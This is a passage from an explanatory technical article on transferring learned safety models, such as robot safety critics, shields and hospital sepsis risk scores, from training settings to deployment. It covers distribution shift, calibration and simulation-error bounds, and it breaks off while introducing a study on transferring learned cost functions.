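# Moving Learned Safety Models from Training to Deployment: Simulation Gaps and Differences Between Sites

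## Safety models, training data and deployment sites

A learned safety model is a component fitted to data to estimate or limit the risk of harm. Robots use such models to avoid falls and collisions, and hospitals use them to identify patients whose condition is about to worsen. Developers usually fit a model in one setting, the source, for use in another, the target. A distribution shift is any difference between the source and the target in the probability distribution of the data. Such a shift can cause a model that worked well in testing to miss harm or raise unnecessary alarms.

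Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, trained controllers for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot to cross rough ground without falling. They trained the controllers in a physics simulator (the source) and then ran them on the physical robots (the target). Simulated motors, floors and sensors never behave quite like real ones, and engineers call this difference the sim-to-real gap.

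The hospital counterpart is an alert for sepsis, a runaway response to infection that damages the organs and is more likely to kill the later treatment starts. Epic Systems, an American maker of hospital record software, supplies a model that scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. When the score passes a threshold chosen by the hospital, an alert prompts clinicians to consider treatment, as Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Epic built the first version on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction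 Model* that, by Epic's own count, the second version was running in 731 hospitals by August 2025.

The source and target can be the same hospitals at different dates. Hospitals can retrain the second version of the sepsis prediction model locally. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes a copy that Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, trained on its patients from January to May 2023 and ran on its patients from spring and summer 2024.

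### Why training happens elsewhere

Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025) estimate in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* that a two-legged robot learning by trial and error needs tens of millions of interactions before it walks stably. On hardware, that would take months of continuous operation, wear out joints, cause serious falls and require a person to stand by to set the robot upright. The disturbances that matter most for safety, such as a hard shove, also happen too rarely on a real robot for it to learn from them. In a simulator, falls do no damage, many copies of the robot can train in parallel faster than real time, and the software provides the exact state of each copy, which a real robot's sensors can only approximate.

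Sepsis models are trained on records of past patients because no hospital would let an infection run its course to improve a data set, and the outcome of a stay is certain only once it is over. Cases are also scarce. Tuttle and colleagues examined 31,951 hospitalisations, of which 1,049 were sepsis cases. A hospital that waited to collect its own examples would have no alert in the meantime, and a small one might never collect enough. However, a patient's record includes only the treatment the patient received, whereas an engineer can rerun a simulated fall with a different action.

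### Five kinds of safety model

A cost function scores a single moment. It takes in the state (the robot's posture, speed and contacts), the action and sometimes the next state, and outputs a number that is higher for worse events. Kim and colleagues assign a cost of 1 whenever any part of the robot except its feet touches the ground, and 0 otherwise. Another of their costs is continuous and equals the speed at which a planted foot slides. They wrote these rules by hand, which works when a simulator reports every contact. When nobody can write the rule down, a network can learn it from examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe.

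A safety critic covers the future as well. It takes in a state and a proposed action and puts out the estimated chance, or the expected cost, of failure later on. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train one from nothing more than an indicator I(s), which equals 1 if the robot has fallen and 0 if it has not. Their critic Q has to satisfy

Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

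where s′ is the next state, a′ the next action, E an average and γ a discount factor below 1. If the robot has already fallen, Q is 1. Otherwise Q is the average value one step later, shrunk by γ, so that with γ = 0.9 a fall that is certain to come in three steps gives 0.9³, or about 0.73. The average runs over what the environment does next and over what the controller does next. A critic therefore belongs to one environment and one way of behaving. If a reckless controller supplied the later actions in the training data, even a careful step gets a high failure estimate, because falls followed it.

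A safety filter, also called a shield, takes the state and the controller's proposed action and outputs the action the robot will carry out. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots, divides the filter into a monitor, which evaluates the command, and an intervention, which replaces an unsafe one. Srinivasan and colleagues use a safety critic as the monitor and rule out every action whose Q exceeds a chosen threshold. Another design checks that a backup manoeuvre to a safe resting state would still be feasible after the proposed command. The replacement may be a fixed fallback or, as in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026), the proposed action changed just enough to make it safe.

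A filter can guard any controller, even one its designers have never examined, but its guarantee holds only within the model of the environment they assumed. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, also prove a limit on filters that tolerate some risk. Suppose the rule allows a robot to fall with probability at most 0.5, and the robot is equally likely to reach either of two slopes, each with a safe path and a path that ends in a fall. A controller that takes the bad path on only one slope satisfies the rule, but one that takes it on both does not. The robot reaches only one slope on any walk, so the filter cannot observe what the controller would have done on the other. It must therefore either block some acceptable controllers or let an unacceptable one through.

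A constrained policy is a controller trained to satisfy a safety requirement. It maps observations directly to an action. In Kim and colleagues' robots, the observations include a speed command, the body's tilt and rotation, and recent joint positions, and the action is a set of 12 joint targets. The action isn't checked separately unless someone adds a filter.

A risk score converts a person's recorded data into a number that is higher when the danger is greater. Epic's model uses data including age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nurses' assessments and medication. It does not select a treatment.

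### The constrained Markov decision process

Engineers commonly state the training problem for a constrained policy as a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It has states s, actions a, a transition rule P that gives the probability of each next state, a distribution of starting states, a reward r(s, a) and a cost c(s, a). For the walking robot the reward might measure how closely it keeps to the commanded speed, and the cost might be the 0-or-1 charge for forbidden contact. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The task is to find the policy that will

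maximise J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to C(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d.

The sums run over time steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and E averages over all the walks that could result from the starting states, the transition rule and the policy. J(π) is the expected discounted reward and C(π) is the expected discounted cost. The discount factor γ gives later events less weight. At γ = 0.99, forbidden contact 100 steps from now counts about 37% as much as the same contact now.

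The budget d is the highest expected discounted cost that the designer will accept. Discounted cost is hard to interpret, so Kim and colleagues start from a probability D that the event occurs at any given step and set d = D/(1 − γ). For example, if an engineer tolerates trunk contact in one step out of 1,000 and γ = 0.99, then d = 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. Each cost can have its own budget. Unlike a single reward with penalties, budgets don't require the designer to decide how many metres of progress a fall is worth.

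The constraint limits only the average cost. A policy that incurs a cost of 0.1 on every walk and a policy that incurs no cost on 99 walks and a cost of 10 on the hundredth both have C(π) = 0.1. *Physical AI* gives this as a reason to keep a filter at run time, since a limit on expected cost cannot guarantee that any individual action is safe.

The average also depends on P. An algorithm that trains in a simulator keeps C(π) within budget under the simulator's transition rule, but the safety of people near the robot depends on C(π) under the real one. The CMDP does not link these two values. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) defines safe transfer as satisfying C(π) ≤ d under the real dynamics with a policy that has acted only in simulation.

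### Learning a risk score from records

A risk score model is trained by supervised learning, without rewards or actions. Developers take records of past hospital stays and, for times when a score would have been due, pair the values on file at that time with a label of 1 if sepsis followed or 0 if it did not. An algorithm then adjusts the model until its outputs fit the labels as closely as possible. The first version of Epic's sepsis model was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. The second is an ensemble of decision trees, in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones.

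Wong and colleagues label sepsis using Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points on a scale of organ failure. In practice, an infection counts as suspected if the record shows a body-fluid culture and a course of antibiotics. The label therefore depends partly on what clinicians ordered, so two hospitals with different ordering habits could label identical patients differently.

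Suppose a hospital runs such a model on 1,000 patients, of whom 40 develop sepsis. The counts below are invented, but they are of the same order of magnitude as those at the Boston-area hospitals that Tuttle and colleagues studied.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 24 | 120 | 144 |
| No alert | 16 | 840 | 856 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis who set off an alert, here 24 of 40, or 60%. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis who do not set one off, here 840 of 960, or 87.5%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 24 of 144, or about 17%. Nurses at this hospital would answer five false alarms for every true one, despite the fairly high specificity, because patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by 24 to 1.

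Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the disease is. If 80 of the 1,000 patients had sepsis and the model kept the same sensitivity and specificity, it would raise 48 true alerts and 115 false ones, and its positive predictive value would rise to 29%. The threshold also matters, because a lower one catches more cases and sets off more false alarms.

A model's measured performance can also differ quite a lot depending on whether each row of the data represents a patient or a single score. A patient who stays three days gets almost 300 scores from Epic's model. An evaluator can count patients and check whether each patient's highest score before the onset of sepsis passed the threshold, or count scores and check whether sepsis followed each one within, for example, eight hours.

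### Ranking and calibration

Discrimination is a model's ability to give cases higher scores than non-cases. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. With 40 cases and 960 non-cases, there are 38,400 such pairs, and an AUROC of 0.86 means that the model orders about 33,000 of them correctly. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because each comparison pairs one case with one non-case, the AUROC does not directly depend on how common the disease is.

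Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Among patients to whom a calibrated model assigns a 10% risk, about 10 in 100 have the event. A model can rank patients perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. For example, among 1,000 patients, a model might assign a risk of 3% to each of the 40 who go on to develop sepsis and 1% to each of the other 960. Every case outranks every non-case, so the AUROC is 1. But sepsis developed in all of the patients assigned 3% and none of those assigned 1%, and the average prediction is about 1.1%, although 4% of the patients developed sepsis. A hospital that treats anyone above 2% would treat exactly the patients who develop sepsis, while one that treats anyone above 10% would treat nobody. Conversely, a model that assigns 4% to everybody is calibrated on these patients but has an AUROC of 0.5.

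*Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava et al., 2025) gives a clinical example of the problem. If a heart-attack model understates every risk 20-fold, its discrimination is unaffected, but a patient whose risk is 40% is told it is 2% and forgoes preventive treatment.

*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes four grades of calibration, from loosest to strictest. The first compares the average predicted risk with the overall event rate. The second adds the calibration slope, which should be 1; a slope below 1 means that predictions are too extreme, with risks too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk patients. The third plots observed frequency against predicted risk, and the curve should follow the diagonal. The fourth requires correct risks for every possible combination of inputs, an ideal that Van Calster and colleagues consider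 utopian.

How much calibration matters depends on how the hospital uses the model's output. Dutta and colleagues note that a score of 60 on Epic's scale does not mean a 60% risk. A hospital that sets its threshold by counting local alerts and missed cases can still use such a score if it ranks patients well by risk. But if a doctor quotes the number to a patient as a risk, or follows a guideline to treat above a fixed risk, the number has to be accurate.

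### Acting and advising

Unlike a risk score, which advises a person who then acts, a control policy directly affects the states it will encounter next. The walking policy selects an action, the action moves the robot, and the new posture becomes the next input. If engineers change the policy, the distribution of states changes too, even on the same floor with the same motors. A small error can move the robot into a posture that training barely covered, where the next error is likely to be larger. A person has no time to step in, since the joint controllers in Kim and colleagues' robots update 4,000 times a second. A safety filter is part of the same loop, so each action it replaces also changes the states that follow.

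A sepsis alert goes to a nurse or doctor, who may examine the patient, order antibiotics or dismiss the alert. Staff can catch a false alarm or dismiss a true one, so the harm from a bad score depends on them as much as on the model. A score does not affect which patient arrives next, so errors do not build up from patient to patient as they do from step to step in a walk. A score can still affect later scores for the same patient, because treatment that follows an alert changes the patient's measurements.

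The contrast affects what each field can learn about a model before acting on its output. A hospital can compute scores for its own patients, hide them from staff and compare them with the patients' outcomes. A robot's logs are less informative about a new policy because they cover the states that the old controller reached, and the new policy may reach different ones.

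## How training and deployment conditions differ

A risk model learns from pairs (x, y), where x is the recorded data about a patient or a robot at some moment and y is the outcome, such as sepsis or a fall. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each pair, and it factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x) = P(y) · P(x|y)

P(x) is how often each input occurs, and P(y|x) is the chance of the outcome for a given input. P(y) is the overall frequency of the outcome, which doctors call its prevalence. P(x|y) describes what cases and non-cases each look like. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) lists the field's different names for shifts, sorted by which of these terms change.

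### Shifts in prediction

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the risk for any given input, P(y|x), stays the same. For example, a fall predictor for robots might be fitted mainly on level floors and then used on a building site, where steep ground is common but a robot on a given slope at a given speed is as likely to fall as before. In hospitals, the usual cause is a different mix of patients. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reports that patients at Emory University were younger than those at Duke University, while those in a data set from the company iCAD were older. A model with exactly the right P(y|x) would stay calibrated after such a shift, but real models only approximate it and tend to be least accurate on inputs that were rare in the training data.

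In a prevalence shift, also called prior probability shift or label shift, P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays the same. The change can be large. In the breast data, 36 of 78 cases in the Duke test set were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at Emory and 447 of 449 in the iCAD set. If a robot's slip detector moves from a wet loading dock to a dry warehouse, slips become rarer, but each one still jolts the joints in the same way. A jolt is then weaker evidence of a slip, because a larger share of jolts have other causes. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) makes the general point that P(y|x) can change even when P(x|y) does not.

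Concept shift means that P(y|x) changes, so the same input carries a different risk. The term is clearest when reserved for changes that a new prevalence cannot explain. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026), on adapting large pretrained models to a particular robot or vehicle, gives the example of a driving model moved to a city where people drive differently. A gap in traffic that was safe to enter in the old city may be dangerous in the new one. In a hospital, the same fever and blood pressure could precede sepsis more often if staff start antibiotics later. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes concept shift as hard to adapt to in general, because the relationship between input and outcome has changed in an unknown way.

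The data can also change because x is measured differently. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) reports that real depth cameras lose data at the edges of objects and get noisier with distance, while many simulators add the same simple noise everywhere. In hospitals, staff decide which tests to order and when. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues, 2025) calls a change in those habits, for example between weekdays and weekends, "clinical presence shift".

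Researchers disagree about whether a model should use such habits as clues. Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, trained models on 7,762 intensive-care patients at one institution. Adding trends in the patients' measurements raised the AUROC for predicting death from 0.790 to 0.819 at 204 hospitals in another database. Adding the timing and frequency of the measurements improved predictions for later patients at the original institution but gave no clear benefit at the 204 hospitals. Jeanselme and colleagues, however, found that a network which also modelled the ordering of tests transferred better from weekday to weekend patients. The variety of the training data may explain the difference. When Pike trained on the multi-hospital database instead, the timing features did help at the single institution.

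Finally, the definition of y can change. *Causality matters in medical imaging* calls this annotation shift and gives the example of health centres whose grading scales differ slightly, so that the same scan gets different labels. Sepsis labels are vulnerable to this because they depend partly on which cultures and antibiotics clinicians order. In robotics, Aljalbout and colleagues note that a simulator can end a trial on an exact collision signal that the hardware lacks. Engineers might instead infer a fall from the tilt of the body, which would count a robot leaning on a wall as fallen.

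A change in how something is measured or defined usually changes P(y|x) in the data, even if the patients and the falls stay the same. If a new thermometer reads one degree too high, patients with a reading of 38.5°C are less ill than patients with that reading were before.

### A case that fits two labels

An engineer may be unable to tell from new data which definition applies, even though the definitions are exact. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 patients at the source hospital have high levels of lactate, a blood chemical that often rises in severe infection. Sepsis develops in 30 of those 200 and in 10 of the other 800. At the target hospital, 300 of every 1,000 patients have high lactate, and nobody knows the outcomes yet.

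If this is covariate shift, the risks of 15% with high lactate and 1.25% without it still hold, and there should be about 54 cases at the target hospital. If it is prevalence shift, 75% of septic patients and about 18% of the others still have high lactate, which adds up to 300 high-lactate patients only if there are about 215 cases. The same lactate readings therefore support two forecasts that differ fourfold. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states the general result that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish the two kinds of shift. An engineer needs outside knowledge, such as whether the hospital has opened a ward for sicker patients.

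A change between sites can be both covariate shift, where P(y|x) stays the same, and label shift, where P(x|y) stays the same. Suppose x is a fasting glucose level and y is diabetes, defined as glucose above a fixed limit. If a second clinic has more diabetic patients, but glucose is distributed as before among those with diabetes and among those without, P(x|y) is unchanged. P(y|x) is also unchanged, because the same limit defines diabetes at both clinics. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) removes this overlap by convention, counting a change as covariate shift only if P(x|y) changes too.

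### Prevalence and false alarms

Prevalence shift is the easiest kind to quantify. For example, a sepsis alert might keep the same sensitivity of 0.60 and specificity of 0.90 when it moves from a hospital where 7% of patients develop sepsis to one where 2% do.

| Per 1,000 patients | Source, 7% | Target, 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 70 | 20 |
| True alerts | 42 | 12 |
| False alerts | 93 | 98 |
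| Positive predictive value | 31% | 11% |

The number of false alerts barely changes, because almost all patients at both hospitals are free of sepsis, but the number of true alerts falls by more than two thirds. Staff see about two false alerts for each true one at the source hospital and about eight at the target. The AUROC is the same at both, so reporting it alone would not show this change. Calibration gets worse. A model that correctly estimated the average risk of alerted patients at the source as 31% would overstate it almost threefold at the target.

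### Why sensitivity and specificity move too

The calculation assumes that septic patients are similar at the two hospitals, but often they are not. Suppose the alert catches 80% of severe cases and 40% of mild ones. If half of the cases at the source hospital are severe, its sensitivity there is 60%. If only a quarter are severe at the target hospital, its sensitivity falls to 50%, even though the model would score any given patient the same way at both.

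Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* why a test's sensitivity and specificity can change with disease prevalence. Many diseases are the upper end of a continuous scale, such as blood glucose, and tests measure the scale with some error, so the people they misclassify are those close to the cut-off. In one simulation, they lowered the prevalence by moving the whole population down the scale. Most of the remaining cases then lay just above the cut-off, so the test missed a larger share of them. Most non-cases lay far below it, so the test raised fewer false alarms. Sensitivity fell and specificity rose, and each varied by about 30% over the range of prevalences they tried.

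Assuming that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed can therefore lead to errors whose direction is hard to guess. In the sepsis example, if sensitivity falls to 0.50 at the target site and specificity rises to 0.95, the positive predictive value is about 17%, higher than the 11% in the table. But the alert then misses 50% of cases instead of 40%.

How researchers recruit patients also affects how accurate a test appears. Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a family doctor reading two reports on a test for a bacterial infection, in a practice where 10% of patients with symptoms have the infection. One report compared obvious hospital cases with patients from an orthopaedic clinic and found a sensitivity and specificity of 97%, which would make a positive result correct 78% of the time. The other studied the general population and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which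 would make a positive result correct only half the time.

Cases of a disease vary in cause as well as severity. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* argues that the real difference between sites is the prevalence of these causes. Sepsis that starts in the lungs affects breathing early, while sepsis from a urinary infection may not. A hospital with more of the urinary kind would have a different P(x|y) as well as a different P(y), so a pure prevalence shift is probably uncommon. Assuming one still gives a useful first estimate when the local case mix is unknown.

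### Shifts in control

Four further kinds of difference can affect a controller, each tied to a part of its decision process. In a hospital, the equivalent of a controller is a treatment policy, which recommends a dose based on the patient's current state. The table gives an example of each difference.

| What changes | Robot | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Transition dynamics: what follows a given state and action | The battery's voltage sags under load, so the joints deliver less torque | Patients with weaker kidneys clear a drug slowly, so each dose lasts longer |
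| Sensing: what the policy observes | A motion sensor drifts during a long shift | Blood pressure comes from an hourly cuff instead of a continuous line in an artery |
| Actuation: what happens to a command | Slack in the gears delays each movement | The pharmacy takes an hour to deliver an urgent antibiotic |
| Starting states: where each run begins | The robot starts on a slope, half crouched | Patients arrive by transfer, late in their illness |

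A change in dynamics can change the probability that a given action in a given state leads to failure, which is a concept shift for a safety critic. If only the starting states change, the critic is applied to a different mix of states, but the risk of each action in each state stays the same. This is a covariate shift.

Starting states are easy to overlook because a simulator can set them freely. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that simulated trials can begin with objects at precise positions and preset speeds that no one can reproduce on real hardware. The controller may therefore never have trained in the states it starts from in deployment.

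*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats a late command as an actuation problem, whereas *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* puts latency in a class of its own. If a robot needs a command every 20 milliseconds and its policy takes 50 to compute one, the newest output is three control steps old, rounding up. If the robot holds its last command, it ignores its current joint positions, and errors build up. If it keeps following the last plan while correcting with fresh joint readings, *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* shows that the loss stays within a constant multiple of how far the plan drifted during the delay. This holds only if the tracking loop is contracting, meaning it shrinks deviations over time.

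### From simulator error to real cost

A CMDP limits expected cost in the simulator, and the simulation lemma limits how much higher that cost can be in the target environment. Suppose one fixed policy runs in both environments from the same starting state, with the same cost function and a cost per step between 0 and c_max. Suppose also that, for every state and action, the simulated and real distributions of the next state are at most ε apart in total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event. For example, if ε = 0.01 and the simulator gives a 3% chance of falling at the next step, the real chance is between 2% and 4%.

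Let V_sim(s) and V_real(s) be the expected discounted costs from state s onwards. Each equals the immediate cost plus γ times the average value of the next state s′. The immediate costs are equal, so they cancel:

V_real(s) − V_sim(s) = γ ( E_real[V_real(s′)] − E_sim[V_sim(s′)] )

Adding and subtracting E_real[V_sim(s′)] splits the right-hand side into two parts:

γ E_real[V_real(s′) − V_sim(s′)] + γ ( E_real[V_sim(s′)] − E_sim[V_sim(s′)] )

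Write Δ for the largest gap between V_real and V_sim in any state. The average of V_real(s′) − V_sim(s′) cannot exceed Δ. The other part compares averages of one function, V_sim, under two distributions. That function lies between 0 and c_max/(1 − γ), so moving a share ε of the probability can change its average by at most ε c_max/(1 − γ). Therefore

Δ ≤ γΔ + γ ε c_max/(1 − γ)

and, after collecting the Δ terms,

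Δ ≤ γ ε c_max/(1 − γ)².

If the starting states also differ, by a total variation distance of ε₀, the same reasoning adds at most ε₀ c_max/(1 − γ).

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proves the lemma in this total-variation form. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, replace its bound with the exact worst case, which is c_max/(1 − γ) − c_max/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) when the cost functions are equal. The table compares the two bounds for ε = 0.01 and c_max = 1.

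| γ | Highest possible cost | Simulation lemma | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |

The lemma is informative at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.99 almost any cost satisfies it, even though the simulator is just as accurate at each step. Even the exact figure is far too weak for a safety budget such as the 0.1 given earlier for trunk contact. To guarantee that the real cost exceeds the simulated cost by at most 0.1, ε would have to be about 0.00001.

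### Why errors compound

The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears twice in the lemma because a longer task increases both the number of steps at which the simulator can be wrong and the number of later steps whose cost each error can raise. Increasing γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the effective length 10 times greater and the bound 110 times greater.

Lobel and Parr use a two-state example to prove that their figure is exact. The example can be restated with a robot that is either standing or fallen. In the simulator a standing robot never falls, but in reality it falls with probability 0.01 at each step, never gets up, and incurs a penalty of 1 per step from then on. After 100 steps, the real robot has about a 63% chance of having fallen (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). At γ = 0.99, its expected discounted penalty is 49.7, compared with 0 in the simulator. The older lemma gives 99 because it adds an error at every step, even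 for robots that have already fallen, so the total probability it counts as misplaced can exceed 100%.

Small errors may also stay hidden for a while, since each step of a task can look competent on its own. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes robot arms that misjudge something early in a task and fail only when they later touch an object.

### Why the worst case may overstate the harm

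The real cost reaches the worst case only if every simulator error permanently moves the robot from a safe state to one that is as costly as possible. Many errors only put a foot slightly to one side, and a controller with good feedback corrects for this on the next step. The lemma also uses the largest error in any state, including states that the policy never visits. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version that averages the error over the states and actions the policy encounters in the model. That average can be tiny if the simulator is poor only for a robot lying on its back and the policy almost never puts it there.

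Total variation can also overstate small errors in physical motion. If a simulator without randomness predicts that a foot will land at exactly 10.0 cm and the real foot always lands at 10.1 cm, the two distributions share no outcomes, so the distance between them is 1, the maximum. The lemma then places no limit on the cost, even though the error is only a millimetre. Measures that account for physical distance avoid this problem, and SPiDR trains policies with a penalty based on a related bound.

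Training searches for policies that do well in the simulator, and Aljalbout and colleagues warn that such policies can succeed by exploiting its inaccuracies. A policy that has learned to use a spot where simulated feet grip impossibly well will keep returning to it. It therefore encounters worse simulator errors than a randomly chosen policy would, so an average error measured under some other policy could be far too low.

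### Large shifts and harmful shifts

The size of a shift does not reliably predict how much harm it does. Aljalbout and colleagues separate the reality gap, their name for the sim-to-real gap, from the performance gap, which is the difference between a given policy's results in simulation and in reality. They add that a simulator cannot copy reality perfectly and does not need to, since a policy can be robust to the differences. For a safety model, the comparison should include costs as well as rewards, because a robot may reach its destination as quickly as it did in simulation but bump into more people on the way.

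Repainting a warehouse changes every camera image taken in it. This does not affect a walking controller that senses only joint angles and body tilt, but it could be disastrous for an obstacle detector that learned to pick out grey pallets against white walls. A change in an input is harmless when the model ignores that input. Inputs with no real connection to the outcome can still matter, because models often learn accidental associations from the training data. Hospitals also do not always record the changes that cause harm. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* simulated several shifts in medical images and found considerable drops in performance for patients with other illnesses and for images of lower quality. Clinics may not routinely assess either, so these shifts could go unnoticed unless they can be detected from the images themselves.

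A small change in friction can matter more than an obvious change in appearance. Suppose a walking robot pushes sideways against the floor with 45% of the force that presses its foot down. The foot holds on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.5 but slides on one with a coefficient of 0.4. If the simulator used 0.5 and the real floor has 0.4, the robot would slip whenever it pushed that hard, even if the simulator were perfect in every other way.

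A change in how an outcome is defined can matter just as much. In the earlier example, 24 of 144 alerts were correct. If a second hospital counts only infections confirmed by a laboratory culture, and 12 of the 24 meet that definition, the positive predictive value falls from 17% to 8% even though the patients' vital signs are the same.

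## What stays the same between two environments

Moving a model rarely changes everything it depends on. A warehouse robot may face a more slippery floor, but hitting a person is as bad as it was before. A second hospital may order different tests for patients whose infections run the same course. If engineers know which parts of a model a change affects, they can keep the others. The argument for this kind of partial reuse has three premises:

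1. A safety model has parts that engineers can separate.
2. Some parts depend only on what counts as harm, while others also depend on the source's dynamics or working practices.
3. A part works unchanged in the target only if everything it depends on is the same there.

If the premises hold and the target environment shares the same definition of harm, engineers can reuse any part of the model that depends only on that definition, but they have to check or relearn the rest.

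Premise 1 is true only of models designed to have separable parts. A constrained policy is usually a single network, and nobody can extract from its weights the part that keeps the robot's trunk off the ground.

Premise 2 holds only approximately in practice. A hand-written cost for trunk contact comes close to depending on harm alone, but a learned cost also depends on its training examples. If those examples came from a robot that never approached a staircase, the learned cost of stairs is a guess, however dangerous stairs are at both sites. Harm can also depend on the robot's body. A bump at walking pace that is a nuisance from a 5 kg robot may cause an injury if the robot weighs 50 kg.

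Premise 3 is too strict if taken literally, because no two sites are identical and a part often tolerates small changes. It is also only a necessary condition, since a part whose basis is unchanged can still fail on inputs that were rare in its training data.

### What each part absorbs

The parts used in reinforcement learning can be put in order by how much of the source they absorb.

| Part | What it depends on | What can change without affecting it |
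|---|---|---|
| Cost function | The definition of harm and the inputs it reads | The floor, the motors, the task and the controller |
| Safety critic | The definition of harm, the dynamics and the controller's later behaviour | The task, if the controller stays about as cautious |
| Constrained policy | All of the above, plus the reward and the cost budget | Nothing, in principle |

Suppose a robot is about to step onto a wet patch. The step causes a fall with probability 0.1 in the simulator and 0.3 on the real floor, and a robot that gets across is safe afterwards. A fall has a cost of 1 in both places, so the cost function needs no change. A critic with a discount factor of 0.7 would learn a value of 0.07 in the simulator, but the correct value on the real floor is 0.21. A filter that blocks every action with a value above 0.1 should stop this step, but with the simulator's critic it allows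 it.

### Safety Q-functions

Srinivasan and colleagues' method, safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning (SQRL), trains a safety critic where failures are tolerable and then reuses it to protect a robot that is learning a new task. In the critic's equation, given earlier, only the failure indicator I(s) concerns harm. The next state s′ comes from P_pre, the transition rule of the pre-training environment, and the next action a′ comes from π̄, the controller that acts there.

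The controller π̄ is a masked version of an ordinary policy π. The mask removes each action whose Q exceeds a threshold ε and rescales the other probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose π chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the actions have Q values of 0.15, 0.04 and 0.02, and ε is 0.1. The masked policy never takes the first action and takes the other two with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4.

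SQRL collects the critic's pre-training data with the masked policy so that reckless behaviour doesn't inflate the critic's estimates. SQRL favours actions whose estimated risk is just below the threshold, so that the critic learns where the boundary is.

In fine-tuning, the robot starts from the pre-trained policy and learns the new task. The mask screens every action, and if no sampled action passes, the robot takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. The learning rule also penalises the policy for favouring actions whose estimated risk is above the threshold. The published fine-tuning algorithm updates the policy but not the critic.

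The default settings were γ = 0.7 and ε = 0.1, so the mask does not block actions that lead to a fall many steps later. An action that is certain to lead to a fall in seven steps has a Q of 0.7⁷, or about 0.08, which is below ε, so the mask allows it.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy the robot tries during fine-tuning keeps its discounted failure probability below ε. They assume that the critic is exact, that pre-training covered every state and action the robot meets later, and that the robot can get from each safe state to another safe state. They also assume that any action that can lead directly to failure does so with probability above ε. This last assumption excludes an ordinary floor on which each step has a 1% chance of ending in a fall.

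The proof also relies on an unstated assumption that the transition dynamics are the same in pre-training and in the target task. The critic is exact for P_pre, but the proof uses a single P for both. The guarantee therefore covers a new goal in the same environment, but not a change in dynamics, such as a new floor.

The experiments were all in simulation, and most likewise changed the goal but kept the physics. A four-legged robot pre-trained to walk at 0.3 metres per second had to learn to walk at 0.4. It fell in about 5% of attempts while learning, and a robot without the critic fell about three times as often. When the task was to rotate a cube with a robot hand, SQRL dropped the cube least often, but an unconstrained learner performed better by the end of training.

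One variant did change the dynamics. Srinivasan and colleagues raised the friction of the robot's feet by 25% and report that the method still worked. Since extra grip makes slipping less likely, this is weak evidence about floors more slippery than the simulator's. They also fine-tuned a robot while randomising its friction and masses, and suggested real hardware as a next step.

### Moving a learned cost to another body

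A cost function should transfer to new dynamics better than a critic does. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) tested this in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* by learning a cost function with one simulated robot and using it to train another.

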